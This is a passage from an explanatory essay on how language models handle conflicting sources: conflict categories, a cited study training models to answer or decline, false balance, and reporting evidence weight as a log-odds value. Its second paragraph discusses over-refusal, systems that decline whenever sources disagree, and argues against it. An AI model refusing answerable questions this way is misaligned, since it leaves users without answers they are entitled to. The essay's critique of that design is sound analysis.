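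Models were not very good at identifying the category, with a highest accuracy of 65%, compared with 35% for always guessing "no conflict". The categories themselves may be part of the difficulty. If two documents give different opening years for the bridge, the question belongs under misinformation if one document is clearly inaccurate, but under conflicting opinions if historians have reached no consensus. These two categories call for opposite responses, and the model can't know which applies until it has weighed the evidence for each year.

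In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) use the same five categories and argue that a system that refuses whenever sources disagree is no better than one that treats all documents as interchangeable, because a carefully limited answer is often still possible. They trained four models to judge each document, name the type of conflict, and then answer or refuse. The test set had 736 questions, including 128 that the documents couldn't answer. Models were scored from 0 to 1, with refusals rewarded on those 128 questions and penalized on the others. Every trained model scored at least 0.83, while no model without this training scored above 0.43. However, the training and test sets both take refusal questions from the same earlier dataset, so the models may have partly learned to recognize its style.

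### False balance

Neutral summaries can mislead by creating *false balance*, which means presenting a settled question as a debate between comparable sides. Cheon cites research showing that false balance erodes the public's perception of a scientific consensus. CONFLICTS is open to this objection. Cattan and colleagues examined failed responses about conflicting opinions, and a common error was presenting several views "with a strong bias toward one perspective". But if 30 careful trials support a treatment and one small study doesn't, an accurate summary should strongly favor the treatment.

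Instructions meant to make models fairer can cause the same problem. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes a prompt that sensibly tells the model not to trust a document just because it is longer or uses stronger language. The prompt also tells the model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. Applying the same standards to both sides is fair, but a model could easily take the instruction to mean that it should find both sides equally well supported.

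A model could reserve neutrality for questions that deserve it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts one-sided coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user hasn't asked for a single side. Under that definition, a model can reject the claim that the earth is flat without being biased, but someone still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and many disputes are less clear-cut.

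A better reply is that a model can disclose the weight of the evidence along with the conflict. "Sources disagree about the year" doesn't tell the user that one source is an engineer's certificate and the other an anonymous forum post. With "The completion certificate gives 1931, and one anonymous forum post gives 1934," the user can see which year has better support. A skeptical model could write that sentence too, since the sentence doesn't endorse either year.

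Weight can also be a number. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures the weight of a piece of evidence by how far it moves a model's belief:

*w* = logit(*p* after) − logit(*p* before), where logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

Evidence that multiplies the odds by 19 has a weight of log 19, or about 2.9, whatever the reader believed beforehand. Such evidence moves someone who started at 50% to 95%, and someone who started at 10% to 68%. Reporting the weight therefore shows both readers how much the evidence should change their minds without prescribing a final belief.

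But the model has to judge the weight correctly, and its confidence may be a bad guide. In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) built a system that chooses between asserting, hedging and declining according to a claim's source and the model's confidence. In a test with a very small model and 60 facts, wording based on the probability of the answer's words was worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wording based on whether the model repeated its answer when asked again did better, but still not well. Until models judge their confidence more reliably, it is probably safer for them to name the sources and describe what kind of documents they are than to hedge the answer.
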